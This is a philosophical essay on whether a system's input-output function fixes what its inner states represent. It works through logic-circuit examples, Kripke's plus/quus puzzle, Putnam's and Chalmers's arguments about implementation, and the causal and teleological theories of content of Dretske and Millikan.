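# Can an Input-Output Function Fix What a State Represents?

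## What the question asks, and a small circuit that shows the difficulty

A representation is a state that stands for something, usually something outside the system that has the state. Cognitive scientists explain how a rat finds food by supposing that states inside the rat represent places, and how a child adds numbers by supposing that states inside the child represent quantities. Engineers now talk in the same way about states inside trained neural networks. What makes a physical state represent one thing rather than another is an old problem with no agreed answer. Since the 1980s, many of the proposed answers have held that a state represents what it does because of its own function or because of the function that the system around it computes.

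An example from Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, introduces the basic terms. A man misses his train because he thinks it is not yet eight o'clock. The vehicle is the physical state in his head that represents the time, presumably some pattern of neural activity. Its content is what it represents, that it is not yet eight. Because it has this content, the state can be correct or incorrect on a given occasion. Here it was incorrect, so the man misrepresented the time. This error explains his lateness. If he was wrong by fifteen minutes, that is why he reached the platform nearly fifteen minutes after the train had left.

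An account of representation has to give a state content definite enough that the state can sometimes misrepresent, which is harder than it looks. Martínez (2025), in the encyclopedia article *Mental Representation*, considers a toy theory on which a state represents whatever causes it. A red wall in ordinary light and a white wall under a hidden red bulb can cause the same state, so on this theory the state means "a red wall, or a white one under red light", and nobody could ever be wrong about the colour of a wall. Replacing causation with correlation doesn't solve the problem. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. Its activity correlates with an edge in the image, with the boundary between two objects and with a bit of texture, and correlation alone gives no reason to prefer any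 of these as the content.

### Three senses of "function"

In mathematics, a function is a mapping. Addition maps 2 and 3 to 5, whether someone uses an abacus or their fingers. A system's input-output function is likewise a mapping from its inputs to its outputs, whatever happens in between. Physical systems contain voltages or gears, not numbers, so saying that a machine adds also requires an interpretation, an assignment of meanings to its physical states. According to Egan (2018), in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, a machine computes addition if its physical states can be mapped to numbers so that the states mapped to *n* and *m* cause the state mapped to *n* + *m*.

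A state's causal role, by contrast, is what typically causes the state and what the state causes in turn. For example, the late traveller's state comes from a glance at a slow clock and leads to an unhurried walk. Two states can have quite different causal roles inside two systems that share an input-output function.

"Function" can also mean purpose, what a part is supposed to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* ties this sense to biology, where an item's function is usually what natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. Learning and deliberate design can also give an item its function. The literature also calls this "proper function" or "teleological function". As Martínez points out, hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Both effects are useful, since the noise helps doctors, but a heart that stops pumping is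 malfunctioning, while a silent heart that pumped well would not be.

Writers easily switch between these senses of "function". *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1978 claim that the content of a vehicle "is and must be a function of its function in the system". The first "function" is mathematical, and the second means a causal role.

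### Three claims of different strength

Somebody who holds that function fixes content might mean any of the following.

- The strong claim: the input-output function alone fixes what the system's states represent, its inputs and outputs included.
- The middle claim: once the inputs and outputs have meanings from some other source, the input-output function fixes the content of the states in between.
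- The weak claim: the input-output function fixes content only together with something more, either a purpose or facts about the inner workings.

The strong claim invites the objection that every function could then be read as a representation. The middle claim sounds more modest, and people often have it in mind when they infer from a system's good performance on a task that it must "have a concept" of something. Purpose-based theories of content belong under the weak claim. So does the proposal of Fresco, Artiga and Wolf in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*. They use purpose, where needed, to settle which computation a system performs when its physical states could be sorted in more than one way.

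### Four bits and one answer

Psychologists have long used a test in which an animal or a child sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs share the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not managed it. Geiger and colleagues draw a small circuit for the task, with four inputs, each 0 or 1. One gate outputs 1 if the first two inputs match and 0 if they do not, and another does the same for the last two. A final gate outputs 1 if these two results agree and 0 if they do not. So (0,0,1,1) gives 1 because both pairs match, (0,1,1,0) gives 1 because neither does, and (0,1,1,1) gives 0 because only the second does.

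Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for saying that a state has a particular content, and the circuit's inner state meets all three for the content "the last two match". It carries information about whether the last two inputs match. The circuit uses that information, because the output depends on it. The state can also be wrong, because if both inputs are 1 and somebody forces the state to 0, it indicates a mismatch that is not there. Geiger and colleagues say explicitly that this reasoning takes the meanings of the inputs and outputs for granted.

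The same table of inputs and outputs also fits the description that the circuit outputs 1 exactly when the number of ones among its four inputs is even. A pair of bits matches exactly when it contains an even number of ones, either none or two. If the two pairs agree, their counts of ones are both even or both odd, so the total is even. If they disagree, one count is even and the other is odd, so the total is odd. The total is even in 8 of the 16 rows: one with no ones, six with two, and one with four.

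That argument does not depend on which inputs are paired. A circuit that compares the first input with the third and the second with the fourth produces the same 16 answers, as does one that compares the first with the fourth and the second with the third. A device can also produce these answers without comparing pairs, by reading the inputs from left to right and tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. After three inputs, this device is in a state that represents either "an odd number of ones among the first three" or "an even number of ones among the first three", and no state in the original circuit has either content. These devices all have the same input-output function, but their inner states represent different things, so the function does not fix what those states represent.

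### Adding more cases

Testing the devices on more than the original 16 rows can tell them apart, up to a point. Let each input take the value 0, 1 or 2, which makes 81 rows, and consider (0,1,2,2). The first two inputs differ and the last two match, so the original circuit outputs no. A circuit that instead pairs the first input with the third and the second with the fourth compares 0 with 2 and 1 with 2. Neither pair matches, so the two results agree and the circuit outputs yes. These two circuits disagree on 24 of the 81 rows. They disagree only when all three values occur, so they can't disagree when the inputs are all zeros and ones. The parity device gives the same answer as the original circuit on (0,1,2,2), which contains a single one, but not on (0,2,1,1), which contains two.

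| How the device works | The 16 rows of zeros and ones | (0,1,2,2) | (0,2,1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares first with second, third with fourth | same table | no | no |
| Compares first with third, second with fourth | same table | yes | yes |
| Compares first with fourth, second with third | same table | yes | yes |
| Tracks whether the count of ones is odd or even | same table | no | yes |
| Looks the answer up in a stored list | same table | no | no |
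| Compares the original pairs, but signals "different" | same table | no | no |

This approach cannot rule out the last two devices. One is a lookup table, which stores an answer for every row and can be filled in with the original circuit's answers on all 81. It has a state for each complete row but none for "the first two match". Shea makes the general point that an input-output mapping leaves open what happens inside the box, and that a lookup table or several different algorithms could usually produce it. The other device compares the same pairs as the original, but its inner gates output 1 when the two inputs differ. Flipping both inner results doesn't change whether they agree, so the final answer is the same on every row, however many values the inputs can take. This device differs only mildly from the original, since it draws the same distinctions, but the inner signal that means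 "same" in one circuit means "different" in the other.

### Three problems in one circuit

So far we have taken the zeros and ones as given. But a physical circuit contains voltages, and somebody has to decide that a high voltage counts as 1. Suppose they instead count a low voltage as 1 on every wire. If an even number of the four inputs are high, then an even number are low, so the inputs fall into the same two groups as before. However, the output that used to count as 1 now counts as 0. The circuit behaves exactly as it did, yet it now outputs 1 when the number of ones is odd, which makes it a test for whether the pairs disagree. The relabelling problem is that one physical behaviour counts as different input-output functions under different interpretations. This is most serious for the strong claim, which says that content comes from the input-output function, because nobody can say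 whether the circuit computes matching or mismatching without first assigning meanings to its inputs and outputs.

The blog post *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* disputes that anything is left open here. It accepts that one device can count as an OR gate under one reading and an AND gate under another, but holds that the device's computational description is complete once its behavior under each input voltage is specified. That is right about the mapping from voltages to voltages. But it does little to support the strong claim, because such a mapping involves no faces, numbers or matches, and the post itself treats content as a gloss that does not explain what the device does.

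The middle claim avoids this trouble by taking the meanings of inputs and outputs as given. Anyone who holds it must still determine which function the system computes, and the evidence for that is always a finite list of cases. An observer who has seen only zeros and ones has seen 16 of the 81 rows. The other 65 can be filled in with yes or no in 2⁶⁵ ways, about 37 billion billion, and each gives a different input-output function that fits everything observed. Scientists regularly face this extrapolation problem. If a child passes the test with shapes and faces, Geiger and colleagues suggest trying it with arrows that point up or down. A child who fails with arrows represented, at best, sameness within some narrower domain. Each new test removes some candidates, but the list of possible inputs from the open world never ends.

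Even the complete table cannot show that an output is an error. If a fault makes the circuit output 1 on (0,0,0,1), its table has nine 1s instead of eight, and the circuit computes that new table perfectly. Calling the extra 1 a mistake requires a standard from outside the table, such as what the circuit was built to do. Geiger and colleagues face the same difficulty with a network that almost implements the matching algorithm. A different algorithm that includes the network's deviations describes the network more accurately, and under that description the network never misrepresents anything.

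Suppose the inputs and outputs already have their meanings, the whole table is known and no faults occur. One input-output function can still be computed through different intermediate states with different contents, which is the decomposition problem. The rival circuits show that the middle claim fails for this reason. Geiger and colleagues describe a further rival in which one inner state registers whether the first two inputs match, while another computes the final answer directly from all four inputs and passes it to the output. The state for the first pair carries its information, but nothing depends on it.

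We can reveal the real differences between these devices by intervening, that is, by setting an inner state to a chosen value and observing what changes downstream. If we hold the original circuit's first inner state at "match", the output is wrong on the eight rows where the first two inputs differ. If we do the same to the circuit that compares the first input with the third, the output is wrong on the rows where those two differ. On (0,1,0,0), the first circuit then wrongly outputs 1, while the second correctly outputs 0. Altering one entry in the lookup table makes one row wrong. Shea counts such patterns among the reasons for treating vehicles as real parts of a system, because a misrepresentation at one stage leads to errors at later stages that make sense given what the faulty state was about.

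A philosopher could still choose not to worry about this. Donald Davidson and Dennett ascribed beliefs and desires to a whole person based on behaviour, without supposing that each belief is a separate physical item, and Shea grants that this remains a viable view of beliefs and desires. But anyone who takes this view gives up on saying what any particular inner state is about, which is what a neuroscientist who records from a cell wants to know.

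Access to the inside doesn't always settle the matter either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on a simpler task, telling whether two bits differ, and then listed the candidate explanations of how it worked. Although every weight was open to inspection, they found that many different parts of the network could each do the whole task alone, and that any one of these parts could be consistently interpreted as several different sequences of logic gates.

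## Too many functions fit one system: Kripke, Putnam, Searle and Chalmers, 1982 to 1996

In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke published *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, which draws a sceptical argument about meaning from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings. Kripke's sceptic claims that we could know everything about a person who does sums, including what goes on in her head, and still find nothing that makes it true that she has been adding all along, rather than computing some other function that agrees with addition so far. This claim is stronger than the extrapolation problem for a circuit or a child, which seems to arise because observers have seen too few cases to tell which function the system computes.

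### Plus and quus

Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Somebody asks her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. The sceptic says that she should have answered 5, because by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which he defines like this:

- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both below 57;
- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise.

Both functions give 22 for 12 and 10, and they give the same answer for every other sum she has ever done. They differ for 68 and 57, since 68 is not below 57. Kripke grants that the suggestion is wild and surely false. But if it is false, some fact about the woman must make it false, and the sceptic challenges her to name it.

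He agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*, he also allows her perfect recall of her past and lets her cite any kind of fact. If she still can't find one that makes her an adder, he concludes that there isn't one.

She might say that she learned a procedure. To add 68 and 57, she counts out 68 marbles, then 57 more, pushes the two heaps together and counts all the marbles. The sceptic answers that by "count" she has always meant "quount", which agrees with counting on every heap she has handled before but not on this one. He can reinterpret any further instruction in the same way.

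A better reply is that a person means addition by "plus" if she is disposed to give the sum when asked. This is close to the idea that an input-output function fixes content, except that the function now covers answers she would give as well as those she has given. It rules out quus as first defined, because she was disposed to answer 125 to 68 + 57 even before anyone asked.

Kripke objects that dispositions are finite too. Most numbers are so long that she would die before reading them out, so she has no disposition to answer questions about them. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers, and then everything she would ever say fits both functions. We can't rule this out by saying that she would give the sum if she had a bigger brain and a longer life, because nobody knows what a person with a vastly enlarged brain would say. Kripke points out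 that she might go insane. If we add that she would still be carrying out her intention to add, we assume what we were trying to explain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reports Simon Blackburn's answer that ordinary dispositions cover situations that will never occur. A fragile glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although nobody will ever get it there. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass could break there while remaining the same sort of glass, whereas the woman might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. With such a brain she could also beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, but this doesn't mean she has the potential to beat him now. Boghossian seems to have the better argument, because an appeal to her dispositions has to be about her as she actually is.

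People also make mistakes, some of them regularly. Suppose a man always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that he means addition and gets it wrong. But if his dispositions fix what he means, he means a different function, addition without carrying, and computes it perfectly. Jared Warren proposed in 2020 that the only dispositions that count are stable ones that show up in normal situations, when the speaker is clear-headed rather than drunk or exhausted. This excludes slips, but someone who meant a quus-like function and regularly got it wrong could have the same stable dispositions as someone who meant addition and got it right. To exclude that person, we would apparently have to count a situation as normal only if the speaker in it means addition.

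Kripke's main objection to dispositions is that they describe what a person will say, while meaning settles what she ought to say. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning involves an "ought", but nearly all of them accept the weaker point that a word or state with content makes some uses correct and others incorrect. That point is enough for the question of representation, and the example of the man who forgets to carry shows that dispositions alone have trouble accounting for the difference between correct and incorrect uses.

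David Lewis suggested in 1983 that addition is objectively a more natural thing to mean than quaddition, whose definition needs an extra "otherwise" clause. Adding large numbers is going on in the same way as before, while quadding them is doing something different, and nothing in the speaker amounts to an intention to switch. Boghossian sees no notion of naturalness that would cover both physical properties, where Lewis first needed it, and mathematical functions. Lewis's idea also has the odd result that what the speaker means depends on which functions are natural, independently of anything she could tell us about herself.

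Kripke extended the argument to adding machines, which face both difficulties. A calculator with an eight-digit display behaves like an adder, but also like infinitely many other devices whose functions differ from addition once numbers reach nine digits. If a key sticks, the result is an error only by some outside standard, as with the faulty four-input circuit.

### One gate, two logical functions

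Kripke's point about finitude applies only to functions with more cases than anyone can check. A logic gate with two inputs has four cases, so an engineer can test them all. Curtis-Trudel, in *Computation in Context*, describes a gate whose output is 5 volts if both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. Its behaviour is completely known, but the relabelling problem remains, because 5 volts can stand for 1 or for 0.

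| First input | Second input | Output | High means 1 | High means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

Under the first reading the gate computes AND, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Under the second it computes OR, whose output is 1 when at least one input is 1. Engineers today usually let high mean 1, but Curtis-Trudel notes that some early electronic computers used the reverse assignment. We can also choose where to draw the line between high and low, and if we put every voltage from 0 to 6 in a single class, this gate never changes state.

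Swapping labels has limits, though. If we choose separately for each of the three wires what its high voltage means, the gate can count as any of eight logical functions, including AND, OR and their negations, but not as the other eight functions of two inputs. For example, it cannot count as a test for whether its inputs differ. Such a test gives each output on two rows of its table, while the gate gives one output on three rows and the other on one, however we label the wires. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that such limits disappear for a system's inner states once we are free to decide which physical states to group together.

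### Putnam's theorem

Putnam argued against computational functionalism, the view that to have a mind is to implement the right kind of finite-state automaton. He had once held a version of this view. A finite-state automaton has a finite list of abstract states and a rule that fixes which state follows which, and it may also have inputs and outputs. In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*, Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton without inputs or outputs. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) goes through the proof using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07.

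The proof begins with the premise that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Light and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly, so its surroundings act as a kind of clock. The proof divides the seven minutes into one-minute intervals. Let *s*1 be the collection of total states the rock passes through in the first minute, *s*2 the collection for the second, and so on up to *s*7. Because the rock never repeats a state, these collections don't overlap.

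Suppose an automaton only alternates between two states, A and B, and runs through ABABABA over seven steps. We can define a physical state *a* as "*s*1 or *s*3 or *s*5 or *s*7", and a physical state *b* as "*s*2 or *s*4 or *s*6". The rock is then in *a* for the first minute, in *b* for the second, and so on, matching the automaton's sequence. For an automaton that cycles through three states, we only need to group the same seven collections differently.

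| Minute beginning | State of the rock | Automaton with two states | Automaton with three states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | *s*1 | A | A |
| 12:01 | *s*2 | B | B |
| 12:02 | *s*3 | A | C |
| 12:03 | *s*4 | B | A |
| 12:04 | *s*5 | A | B |
| 12:05 | *s*6 | B | C |
| 12:06 | *s*7 | A | A |

Putnam still had to argue that being in *a* causes the rock to go into *b*, since showing only that *b* follows *a* would prove little. He claimed that someone could work out that the rock would be in *b* during the next minute if they knew the laws of nature, the rock's exact state at one moment and everything that acted on it from outside afterwards.

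Many readers object that *a* is just a jumble of unrelated conditions joined by "or", not a real state. Lewis made the same complaint about quaddition. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would rule out the rock. If having a mind is an objective matter, whatever rules out the rock must be objective too.

### The version with inputs and outputs

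Putnam accepted that a rock cannot implement an automaton that takes inputs and produces outputs, such as a chess program. A rock has no suitable inputs and outputs, and we cannot freely relabel these as we can inner states. He therefore made the more limited claim that any system with the right outward behaviour realises every automaton that would produce that behaviour. He used the same construction, grouping the system's series of distinct inner states so that they match the states the automaton would have gone through on the same inputs.

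Chalmers uses two machines to show how much this would imply. One outputs zero whatever it receives. The other takes a number, works out whether it is prime, and outputs zero either way. The machines behave identically, so on Putnam's argument the first machine also realises the automaton that tests for primes. Putnam concluded that functionalism collapses into behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only a matter of how one is disposed to behave. On his argument, systems that behave alike share every inner organisation that could produce that behaviour, so inner organisation can't distinguish between them.

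This version matters for the middle claim, which concerns the states between input and output. While it tests a number, the prime tester presumably has a state that stands for the divisor it is trying. If Putnam is right, the idle machine also has this state, along with the inner states of every other pointless calculation that ends in zero. The decomposition problem would then be worse than it first appeared, because the machine would have all the rival sets of inner states at once.

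John Searle argued for a similar conclusion in 1990, in less detail. In his example, as Chalmers reports it, Searle's wall implements the word-processing program WordStar under the right interpretation. Searle concluded from this that computational properties don't belong to physics. On his view, a wall or a brain has molecules and a temperature in itself, but it runs a program only relative to an observer who interprets it that way.

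Philosophers call this a triviality argument, and Curtis-Trudel explains how it would undermine scientific explanations if it succeeded. Suppose a laptop takes time proportional to *n*² to sort a list of *n* items. An engineer explains that this is because it runs selection sort and not the faster mergesort, which takes time proportional to *n* log *n*. For a thousand items, selection sort takes roughly a million steps and mergesort roughly ten thousand. But if the laptop runs every sorting algorithm at once, it runs mergesort too, and the engineer's explanation fails.

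### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers mainly objects that Putnam shows only what the rock did, while implementing an automaton also depends on what the rock would do in other circumstances. To implement the alternating automaton, the rock must go into *b* whenever it is in *a*, however it got there. If a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a state outside all seven collections. Chrisley (1995), in *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation*, likewise objects that Putnam relies on too weak a notion of causation. Chalmers also considers it cheating that Putnam's all-knowing calculator needs information about what acts on the rock during the next minute, because having that information is close to being told the next state.

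The construction also leaves out every state that the automaton doesn't enter on this run. Suppose the automaton also has rules that take it from C to D and from D to E. Nothing in the rock corresponds to these rules, because Putnam matched only the states that occurred in the run. In Chalmers's terms, he reproduced a trace of the automaton, a record of one run, rather than its structure.

Chalmers then shows how a defender of Putnam could repair both faults. Suppose the object contains a clock, a part that goes through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it. The clock makes the transitions reliable. Suppose the object also contains a dial, a part that stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting, combined with the clock, gives a new sequence of physical states, which we can assign to the automaton states that never came up. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore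 implements every automaton that takes no inputs. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind. They follow a fixed path, like a videotape of somebody's life, whereas a thinking person would have acted differently if circumstances had been different.

Adding inputs makes the task harder, because an object that steps through its states like a clock ignores what it receives. An object can still respond to inputs in the required way if it records all of them. Suppose a device reads four bits one at a time, writes each one down, and looks up its answer in a table at the end. We can label its state "odd" when the bits written so far contain an odd number of ones, and "even" otherwise. When it is "odd" and receives a 1, it becomes "even", whichever bits came before, and it would follow the same pattern on any input. It therefore meets all the conditions for implementing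 an automaton that tracks whether the number of ones is odd or even, although it only records the bits as they arrive.

Chalmers proves in general that a system with a dial and a record of its inputs implements every finite-state automaton with the same input-output dependencies as its own. If the idle machine had both, it would test for primes. He finds this result counterintuitive but accepts that it seems unavoidable for automata of this kind. So Putnam's claim about inputs and outputs remains almost entirely true, and functionalism still nearly reduces to behaviourism, at least for systems with an input record and a dial.

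Chalmers argues that the problem arises because each state of a finite-state automaton has no internal structure. He proposes using combinatorial-state automata instead, whose states have several components. For a physical system to implement one, each component must correspond to a separate region of the system, and every combination of component values must lead to the right transitions, including combinations that never occur.

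Suppose an automaton has two cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every step, the first cell becomes 1 if the two cells matched and 0 if they didn't, and the second takes the first's old value. Starting from (0,0), the cells go to (1,0), then (0,1), then back to (0,0), so they never reach (1,1). To implement this automaton, a rock would need two regions that we could alter one at a time, and all four combinations, including (1,1), would have to lead to the right successors. Grouping the rock's total states can imitate the run, but it gives no reason to think that changing one region alone would have the right effect. With twenty such cells, more than a million combinations would each need the right successor.

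Keeping a record of inputs in every region doesn't help, because a region's next record would depend only on its current record and the latest input, whereas the first cell's next value also depends on the second cell. The method works only if every region copies the records of all the others at every step. For an automaton with three components, the records then triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length. Chalmers concludes that no system we could ever meet passes the test this way, so any that does pass must have real causal structure among its parts.

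### What the reply leaves open

Chalmers admits that his conditions still allow systems of that absurd size, at least as a logical possibility, and that these shouldn't count. He suggests requiring one uniform mechanism behind each transition, but doesn't say exactly what that means. His conditions may also be too strict. They require each component of a program to have its own region of the system, but a computer with virtual memory moves data around as space becomes free, so a component has no fixed region. Yet he can't drop the requirement, because components would then be just another way of grouping total states, and the extra structure they provide would be lost.

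Chalmers also accepts that one system can implement many automata, as a computer does when it runs two programs. He considers this harmless as long as no system implements all of them. Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, do not rule out a system that obeys the laws of nature and implements several different complex automata at once. If implementing the right automaton is enough for having a mind, such a system might have several minds. A similar worry arises for content, since one region could play different parts in different automata and we would need a reason to prefer one of them.

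Some critics doubt that what a system would have done can matter so much. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, gives up Putnam's full theorem and defends the weaker result that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run. Chalmers would accept that a rock can match a trace, but not that this is enough. He mentions a related puzzle about consciousness from Tim Maudlin. Suppose we block a connection in a currently inactive part of the brain. This changes some facts about what the brain would have done, but it is hard to believe that it changes the person's present experience. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, still list triviality and counterfactuals among the objections to conscious digital machines.

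Whatever the answer for consciousness, the objection has less force against content. A state indicates that two inputs match only if it would normally have been different had they not matched. So a state that coincided with matching inputs on one run, but would have occurred even if they hadn't matched, carries no information about whether they match.

### Implementation relative to a way of regarding the system

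Since the 1990s, philosophers have proposed many further conditions so that rocks and walls don't count as computing everything. Curtis-Trudel lists proposals based on counterfactuals, causes, mechanisms, representation, information, naturalness and practical interests, and judges that none has clearly won. *A Perspective on Putnam's Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional Computation* (2015) takes a more practical approach and looks for a procedure to identify the automaton that a given physical system "naturally" implements.

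Curtis-Trudel doesn't try to block Putnam's conclusion. He proposes that a system implements an automaton only relative to a labelling scheme, which groups the system's physical states and assigns a mathematical value to each group. He draws on Gottlob Frege's remark that a pile of playing cards counts as fifty-two if we are counting cards and as one if we are counting packs. Nobody thinks this makes counting trivial, since the question being asked determines what to count. Similarly, Putnam needs a new scheme for each automaton he finds in the rock. Once we settle on one scheme, which automaton the rock implements, if any, is an empirical question.

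Engineers have good reasons for the scheme they choose. Chip designers wanted two states that are easy to tell apart, so modern chips have a low state near 0 volts and a high state around 2 or 3 volts. A neuroscientist will prefer to group states by known features of neurons, such as how often they fire. Under such a scheme, a rock computes nothing because it has no neurons. If two schemes treat a robot as following different route-finding algorithms, we can ask which one better predicts where the robot goes next.

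This is a convincing defence of computational science, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants computation to fix content. Curtis-Trudel stays neutral on whether any scheme is privileged independently of our interests. A rat that remembers where the food is had its memory before any scientist chose how to group its neurons. If what its inner states represent depended on a scheme chosen to suit somebody's explanatory aims, the rat's memory would be about food partly because of those aims. We would still need something about the rat, its past or its surroundings that favours one scheme over the others.

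### From implementing a function to representing something

Chalmers's conditions do not rule out relabelling. The gate with two inputs meets them whether high means 1 or 0, because its wires are separate, its transitions are reliable, and each of the four cases comes out right on both readings. Curtis-Trudel mentions an argument by Michael Rescorla that two machines with the same causal structure can compute different numerical functions if they belong to different linguistic communities. For example, a machine that adds a 0 to the end of any string of ones and zeros multiplies by ten among people who read the strings as decimal numerals, and doubles among people who read them as binary. This counts against the strong claim, since even the strictest account of causal structure leaves open which function a system computes.

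The middle claim does somewhat better because a mathematical result supports it. Any two finite-state automata with the same input-output dependencies implement a common simpler automaton with those dependencies. One could say that the input-output function fixes the simplest such automaton, and that the automaton's states carry the content. For devices that read bits one at a time and report at each step whether the number of ones so far is odd, the simplest automaton has two states, "odd so far" and "even so far".

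But this sort of content belongs to a device as a whole. It applies equally to a device that flips a single switch at every 1 and to one that stores the whole string, and it doesn't tell us what any part of either device represents. Chalmers notes that anyone who wants functionalism to differ from behaviourism must either accept that the extra inner structure matters or give up finite-state automata as the basis of the mind. Using components to capture that structure means relying on facts about the inside of the device, as the weak claim requires. Even then, a lot depends on which translations from physical states to components we allow. Geiger and colleagues, who restate Chalmers's idea in terms of causal models, warn that looser rules for these translations may allow too many claims about representation. A 2025 theorem about neural networks makes this danger precise.

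These arguments don't show that everything represents everything, because the claim that every physical system implements every function is separate from the claim that every function a system implements involves representation. Putnam's theorem concerns only the first claim. Even if the rock did implement an automaton that counts from one to seven between 12:00 and 12:07, it would represent numbers only if implementing such an automaton were enough for representing numbers, and nothing in Putnam's proof supports that assumption. Curtis-Trudel makes a related distinction about labels. When we write 1 for a high voltage, we are using the numeral to describe the gate, just as we use numerals to record the weight of a stone, and it doesn't follow that the gate represents the number one.

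Chalmers gives good reasons to reject the claim that every system implements every function, but we still need to distinguish implementing a function from representing something. He agrees that every system implements at least a trivial automaton with a single state, so if implementing a function always involved representation, even a rock would represent something.

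## Purpose as what fixes content: from 1984

A rat remembers where the food is because it once found food there, and many philosophers have hoped to explain representation through causal links of this kind. Dennis Stampe and Fred Dretske developed such theories in the 1970s and early 1980s. In the simplest version, a state represents whatever causes it, so nobody could be wrong about the colour of a wall.

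### The disjunction problem

Suppose seeing a horse always puts a woman into a particular brain state. On a dark night, a cow in a field puts her into the same state. She seems to have mistaken the cow for a horse. But on a simple causal theory, the state represents whatever causes it, in this case "horse or cow at night", so it is correct when she sees the cow. The same reasoning applies to any other animal that causes the state, so she can never make a mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction joins alternatives with "or".

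Fodor argued in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984) that the problem is fundamental to causal theories. A picture can resemble a unicorn, but only something real can cause a state. So if the presence of a horse caused the woman's state, a horse was present. If the presence of a horse is also what makes the state correct, then the state was correct. A theory that determines content from causes therefore seems able to assign content only to correct states.

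Dretske had tried to avoid this problem in 1981 by separating learning from later use. While a child is learning what horses are, a teacher makes sure she sees real horses clearly, and she develops a state that carries information about horses. Once the state has this content, a cow can set it off by mistake. Fodor objected that a cow on a dark night would also have set off the state during the lessons, if the teacher had brought one along, so the lessons don't determine whether the state represents only horses or both horses and cows at night.

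Another proposal is to count only the causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that this doesn't exclude enough. Even in good light, a horse affects the brain through a pattern on the retina, so the pattern is a normal cause too. We would also need to explain why the state means "horse" and not "horse in good light", and why it keeps its meaning after dark.

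### Dretske: recruited for what it indicates

Purposes seem promising for fixing content because a thing can have a purpose and fail to fulfill it. In an example of Dretske's that Feser (2010) retells, a faulty doorbell rings when nobody has pressed the button. We still take the ringing to mean that somebody has, because the doorbell's purpose is to signal that. People give the doorbell its purpose, so that kind of purpose can't explain how people's own states have content. Dretske therefore looked for natural purposes, and theories that use natural purposes to explain content belong to teleosemantics.

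Dretske's account starts from indication. A state indicates that a horse is present only if a horse is present and, given suitable background conditions, the state could not have occurred without one, so a state cannot indicate something false. He proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. The state is in error when it fails to perform that function, as when a cow triggers a state whose function is to indicate horses.

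A state can acquire such a function through learning. Suppose a rat has a state that occurs only when a lamp is on, and that pressing a lever produces food only when the lamp is on. The rewards gradually link the state to pressing the lever. As Stich describes Dretske's view, the state now causes the rat to press the lever because it indicates that the lamp is on, so indicating this has become its function.

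Dretske himself found a problem with this in 1986, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in its article on teleological theories. Some ocean bacteria die in oxygen-rich water. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen. If someone uses a bar magnet to lead them up to their deaths, the bacteria seem to have misrepresented where the safe water is. But we could equally say that the magnets have the function of indicating the local magnetic field, which they did correctly. Natural selection favoured indicating where the safe water is by means of indicating the magnetic field. Giving the bacteria a light sensor as well would not settle which of these they represent, because we could then say that they indicate "local magnetic north or dim light".

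Dretske's solution was to require that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways of detecting the same distant thing. No fixed list of nearby signals would then cover everything that might set off the state. This seems too demanding, since it would deny content to inborn perceptual states that can detect things only in fixed ways. By 1988 he appears to have dropped it as a general requirement, although he still thought that a state acquires the kind of content that explains behaviour only through learning. *Indication and adaptation* (Godfrey-Smith 1992) concluded that Dretske's combination of correlation and function fails to produce representation, but that parts of the failure point towards a better theory.

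### Millikan: what the user needs

Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory concerns what happens to a state after it occurs. She holds that every representation passes from a producer, which is supposed to make it, to a user (she usually says "consumer"), which is supposed to respond to it. For example, a beaver that senses danger produces a signal by slapping the water with its tail, and other beavers respond by diving for cover. Producer and user can also be parts of one animal, such as its visual system and the system that controls its movements.

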